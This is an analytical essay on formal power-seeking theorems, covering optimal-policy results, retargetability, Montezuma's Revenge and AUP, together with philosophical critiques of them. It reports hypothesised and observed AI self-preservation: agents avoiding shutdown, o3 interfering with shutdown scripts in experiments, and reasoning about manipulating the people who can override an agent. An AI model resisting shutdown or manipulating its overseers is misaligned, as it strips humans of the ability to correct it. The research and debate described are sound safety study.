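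Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply. It covers agents that maximise average reward per step, so only the state where the agent finally settles or the cycle it repeats matters. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the agent's other worthwhile outcomes share no states with either set, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. As long as there is another such state, an agent maximising average reward tends to end up somewhere else. For example, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room may well cross that spot, but it will probably not stay there for good.

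Designers often model shutdown as a terminal state, one that leads only to itself, so the agent can't come back from it. If most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere, an optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown when it can. The same argument applies to the full game of Pac-Man, where staying alive lets the player reach thousands of long-run outcomes, even though most of the reward functions are nothing like the game's score.

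The conclusion depends on how the model divides the world into states. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the final screen shows the board as it was when the game ended, so the game has many different endings. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked what would happen if every game ended with the same blank "game over" screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. Filan suggested that this made such agents a poor model of smart agents. Turner agreed and said he would look instead at agents with a discount rate slightly below 1, which still care about what happens before the end.

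Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on the same dependence. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of all the others, and by the same theorems most reward functions make it optimal to go there. Dreamland would still be a poor safety measure, because a robot that gets its reward from coffee has no reason to count sheep. This reasoning relies on the robot's actual goal, not on how many goals would favour each choice, so it also weakens the shutdown result. Thorstad adds that a sophisticated agent would probably value all the states in Dreamland about equally, whereas the orbit includes reward functions that value them very differently, such as one that assigns 10 to the fortieth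 sheep and nothing to the forty-first.

Avoiding shutdown also differs from taking power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

### When more power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that even if power is the ability to achieve goals, it isn't true by definition that an optimal agent seeks it. In their counterexample, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3. Yet with random rewards, going north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

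One layout that produces these numbers has three places where the agent can settle, A, B and C. Going north leads to A, from which the agent can continue to B and then to C. Going northeast leads directly to B, from which the agent can reach C but not A. North has more POWER because it keeps all three places within reach. But going north is better only if A has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the agent gets to B or C sooner by going northeast.

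Turner's example on AXRP is a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except to one spot. Spending a moment on an upgrade would add that spot and increase the person's power, but for almost every destination it's better to leave immediately. POWER is an average, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice.

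The two measures agree at a fork, where each action leads to its own set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. There, an agent maximising average reward tends to choose the larger set, which also tends to have more POWER. The counterexample isn't a fork because both routes lead to B and C. Turner and colleagues think forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is a clear case.

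In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves related results for an agent that maximises the expected utility of a final outcome rather than collecting rewards over time. If one choice leaves open every prospect that another does, and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. Tarsney grants that the proof is elementary but thinks the result matters, partly because it implies that such an agent may take some risk or give something up to gain the stronger position. The result is limited because most real choices open some options and close others. In many of these cases neither choice gives more power, and the theory makes no prediction.

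### Side effects and power in one problem

The theorems on power began with a question about attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner said on AXRP that he did not understand why an agent's ability to pursue random goals should be related to the side effects people care about. He worked through small environments and realised that he was also studying why agents with different goals would seek power.

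Proposition 6.9 suggests that under most reward functions, an optimal agent won't break a vase straight away, because doing so reduces what it can do later. But the designers may have mistakenly chosen a reward function that is an exception, as with the factory robot that gains a few steps by knocking over a machine.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli bring both lines of work together. An assistant learns nothing about the true reward function until a human reveals it at a random time *t*, and from then on it acts optimally. The best policy for the waiting period is the one that maximises

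$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right],$$

where 𝒟 now describes the designers' uncertainty about the true reward function and *R̄* is the average of the candidates. The left-hand term is the reward the assistant can expect before the correction. The right-hand term is its POWER when the correction comes, or how well it can then pursue whatever goal it receives.

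Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.8 and a robot can wait in one of two places. One is a trap it can never leave, where it earns 1 per step on average. The other earns 0.8 per step, but once a correction reveals the robot's true goal, it can go elsewhere and collect a total of 8 on average. The trap is worth 5 in total whether or not a correction comes. If the chance of correction at each step is 10%, the open place is worth about 5.1, so the robot should wait there. If the chance is 1%, the open place is worth about 4.2, and the trap is better.

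To test whether this way of scoring agents matches good behaviour, the researchers ran AUP and an ordinary agent in two of the earlier gridworlds and revealed the true reward function at step 10 of 20. They repeated the scoring for 1,000 random reward functions:

| | Options (crate) | Damage (person) |
|---|---|---|
| AUP scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| AUP's average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| AUP's median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |

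The result for Options is good, but in Damage the AUP agent did no better than the ordinary one in a typical case. The researchers did not know why. Pushing a crate into a corner may rule out more random goals than bumping into a person does. If so, random goals are a poor guide to the harm people care about most. The test also favoured AUP, because both drew their reward functions from the same uniform distribution.

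The researchers also wrote a true reward function by hand, giving 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. With this function, AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, which is unsurprising for a method designed to pass these tests. When they reversed the function's sign, so that it rewarded the side effect, AUP was behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage because it had kept both goals within reach.

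Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli do not prove that AUP is the best policy for their problem. One important difference from the best policy is that AUP penalises an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, while the formula above rewards gains. The experiment can't show which is better, because the researchers did not test an agent rewarded for gaining ability. The one variant of AUP they tried still penalised gains but rewarded losses, and before the correction it behaved just like the original in both gridworlds.

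The difference matters because the formula assumes that the correction comes at a time the agent can't influence. The researchers warn that this assumption may be false when people and the agent share an environment. An agent with more POWER may be able to prevent people from correcting it, or may wander too far away for them to reach.

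## From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems on optimal policies are about agents that always find the best plan and see the whole state of their world. Trained agents rarely do either. A network trained on a video game usually plays imperfectly and sees only the current screen, and a household robot can't see behind a closed door.

In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a much weaker condition they call retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if permuting its inputs can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

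### Retargetability

A decision procedure here is anything that takes an input θ and leads to each possible outcome with some probability. The input might be a reward function, a list of utilities or a number. In the simplified Pac-Man game, one set of outcomes, A, contains only death, and another, B, contains the cherry and the apple.

The procedure is retargetable from A to B by *n* permutations if every input that makes A more likely than B can be rearranged in *n* ways into an input that makes B more likely. The rearranged inputs must all be ones the procedure accepts, and they must all be different. Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit, meaning all the rearranged versions of one input,

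$$\#\{\theta : B \text{ more likely than } A\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\theta : A \text{ more likely than } B\}.$$

The proof counts inputs. If *m* inputs in the orbit favour A, each yields *n* inputs that favour B, and these are all distinct, so at least *nm* inputs favour B. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2, because there are two fruits whose utility can be swapped with that of death. The 2021 paper covered only the case *n* = 1. Theorem 3.6 settles a question that paper left open by showing that more permutations guarantee a stronger tendency.

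The agent doesn't have to choose well. Suppose a dial has six settings, and Pac-Man dies at setting 1 and survives at the other five. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the outcome, so *n* is 5. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two-thirds of the time, whatever the input. Even an agent that always picks the ending with the lowest utility survives in four of the six versions, as often as an agent that always picks the highest.

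That last case shows that the theorem rests on weak assumptions and implies little about motives. An agent that picks the worst ending survives because two of the three endings happen to require survival, not because survival is useful to it. So the theorem establishes that retargetable procedures tend to lead to larger sets of outcomes, which is a weaker claim than that they seek power as a means to their goals.

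Some procedures don't meet the condition. For example, Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" procedure that always picks death. Its choice is the same under every permutation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Rewards are rare, which made the game notoriously hard for learning algorithms. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent leaves the first room, since far more situations are possible beyond it.

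The analysis starts with a perfect planner whose reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. If 50 times as many screens require leaving the room as staying in it, at least 50 times as many versions of the reward function make the planner leave as make it stay.

Real algorithms have to learn by trial and error, so Turner and Tadepalli next consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item the agent holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room under any such reward. Swapping the values of a key and a sword doesn't change its behavior, because it never finds the sword. Like the stubborn procedure, DQN can't be retargeted, but only because it isn't skilled enough to get out of the first room.

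Suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, and every item has a different positive value. If the algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two values therefore produces an agent that leaves. By the paper's description, however, an agent could end up with both items, so one that maximised this reward would leave either way. The swap matters only for learners that don't maximise it. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore thoroughly, to be even more retargetable.

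The result depends heavily on what gets permuted. Suppose the agent has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the input assigns a reward to each move and the agent takes the best-rewarded one, four times as many permuted versions lead it to a fatal move as to the safe one. If the input assigns rewards to later outcomes instead, most versions lead the agent down the ladder, because that keeps it alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargeting less worrying and also less useful in practice.

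### Does better training mean more retargetable training?

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the rest of their argument is partly speculative. A good reinforcement learning algorithm can train agents for many tasks, so they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. For example, almost any algorithm can train an agent to stay at the start of Montezuma's Revenge if that earns the reward. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will still produce an agent that behaves the same way, but a strong one will produce an agent that finishes the game.

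They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. They wrote that training an agent in 2022 was not dangerous because no agent could learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay active against its designers' wishes. They predict that once training is good enough, most settings of the reward function will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

I think the weak step is the one from "useful for many tasks" to "retargetable towards power". A company wants to turn a cleaning robot into a cooking robot by changing its reward.

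The company doesn't need a robot that would lock its owners out under some other reward. If every version it would actually train accepts being switched off, then its choice of reward doesn't change whether the robot accepts shutdown, and the theorem doesn't apply to its training procedure.

Turner and Tadepalli list procedures that aren't retargetable, and agents that share human interests, among the cases where their results are no cause for concern. Theorem 3.6 also allows a restricted set of inputs, such as the reward functions that designers might plausibly write, but only if the permuted inputs stay inside that set. The paper does not show that they would in realistic training. Turner and Tadepalli also did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, so part of the original gap remains.

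### Counting versions is not estimating probabilities

Suppose designers choose among the six Pac-Man reward functions and pick each of the two that favour death 45% of the time. The agent then dies in 90% of cases, even though survival is best under four of the six functions. Turner and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote to the 2021 paper.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality, because the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, whereas we want to know what will happen given their choices. An agent maximises its own reward function, so what it would do under a permuted one doesn't affect its behaviour. The count matters only if the designers or the training environment could easily have produced one of the permuted functions.

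In the 2026 paper, Thorstad illustrates this with a man who meets an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and helping has the highest value in six of them. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

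The example works because we already know a good deal about how people turn out. The dispute is over whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably. Thorstad's evidence is that language models make humanlike moral judgements. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. But that is a single conversation about a hypothetical case, and a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

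Tarsney gives the count a more modest role. Treating all permutations as equally likely is a way to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals. If most goals favour power under that assumption, then training has to remove a default tendency to seek power. The argument for catastrophic risk also requires that designers can't be very confident, before deployment, that they have removed it. Tarsney is unsure whether that will be a hard problem. On this reading, the theorems provide a starting estimate, which evidence about actual training could change substantially in either direction.

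Thorstad's 2024 paper adds two objections about the kind of agent in the models. One, the "wise fool" problem, is that the argument requires an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but represents its thinking with simple reinforcement learning. This objection is stronger against the 2021 theorems than against theorem 3.6, which applies to any procedure that meets its condition, however sophisticated. Thorstad replies to the 2022 paper's speculation about advanced agents that it goes well beyond the proofs and needs its own argument.

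The other objection, amorality, is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. In the 2022 paper's terms, an agent is stubborn if it refuses to harm people whatever reward it is given. We can't determine from the theorem whether training will produce such agents.

### What reward does to a trained agent

The argument also assumes that changing the reward function changes what the trained agent pursues to match. Turner questioned this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner and Tadepalli summarise in a footnote. In many training methods, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the network after each attempt. These adjustments strengthen whatever led to the rewarded behaviour, which need not be a desire for reward.

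Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it delivers coffee. It may come to value delivered coffee or a person's thanks, or it may just acquire a habit of walking to the kitchen. All of these would look the same during training, but they could lead to different behavior when the kitchen moves or somebody reaches for the off-switch. We can't tell from the reward function alone which one the robot has learned.

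This is a serious problem for applying the 2021 theorems, which assume that the agent does whatever earns the most reward. It is less serious for the 2022 theorem, which requires only that permuting the reward switches the outcome, however that happens. Turner and Tadepalli suspect, but do not prove, that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

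Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training, and argue formally that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, the coffee robot's training might give no information about the value of being off, so goals that favour staying on and goals that favour shutdown would both fit its training. Clark points out that this replaces one idealisation with another. The agent no longer has to be optimal, but it does need a goal, and we still need to know how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit.

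Turner's view of the work changed. In June 2022, Turner (2022) wrote in the thesis abstract that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". After a conference accepted the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues revised it to point out that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from the policies that real systems learn. In May 2023, Turner went further in a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the 2021 results. Turner wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it had an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Turner thought the 2022 paper treated reward functions more realistically.

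The mathematics is therefore still valid, but Turner objects to using it as a guide to real systems. The note gives only Turner's view, so it is unclear from the note whether Tadepalli agrees.

### From keeping options open to taking over

Even if trained agents tended to keep their options open, it wouldn't follow that they would take power from people. Thorstad calls this gap premise shifting. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorems show only that most versions of a goal favour keeping options open or avoiding shutdown.

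Avoiding shutdown does matter later in the argument, as a reply to the suggestion that people could simply switch off an AI that tried to take over. But that reply assumes the AI is already trying to take over. Power in the papers' sense is also compatible with harmless aims. An agent might put itself in the best position to save whales or drink green tea. This objection seems right about the proofs, since the step from seeking power to taking resources from others is only a conjecture.

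Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix, which is the point of the Dreamland example.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. According to Clark, Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later and towards preserving one's desires, but no bias towards survival. Thorstad adds Gallow's point that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

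Clark's reply to Gallow extends the reasoning about Russell's coffee robot to any goal that being stopped would frustrate, without counting goals. Clark accepts that this establishes an incentive to avoid being stopped but doesn't establish how agents will behave, since that depends on the downsides of acting on the incentive.

The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's point about morality. An agent that cares about human welfare has a strong reason not to destroy humanity, but a much weaker one not to manipulate the few people who can override it. If 1,000 people out of 8 billion can do so, harming them barely changes total welfare. Clark's argument assumes that the agent weighs everyone's welfare equally and adds it up, treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that thinks it might be wrong has a reason to keep its overseers. Clark also excludes agents with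 incomplete preferences, meaning preferences that don't rank every pair of outcomes, but one prominent proposal for making AI accept shutdown relies on such agents.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, including the one it wants most.

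### Shutdown experiments with language models

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested directly whether language models resist being shut down. They asked each model to work through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Across other models and wordings, the rate of interference ranged from zero to 97%.

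Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), suspected that the models resisted shutdown because the prompt left unclear which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to state that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. A general drive to survive is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results. They fit better with a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task, as the coffee robot does.

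The experiments show that trained models can act to avoid shutdown without being asked to, which Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 could not do. The experiments don't test the theorems, though, which describe how one procedure behaves across all the permuted versions of an input. The researchers tested finished models, each with its own fixed training, and varied the prompt's wording by hand. A test of the theorems would train many agents by the same method, permute the reward function between them, and count how many avoided shutdown.
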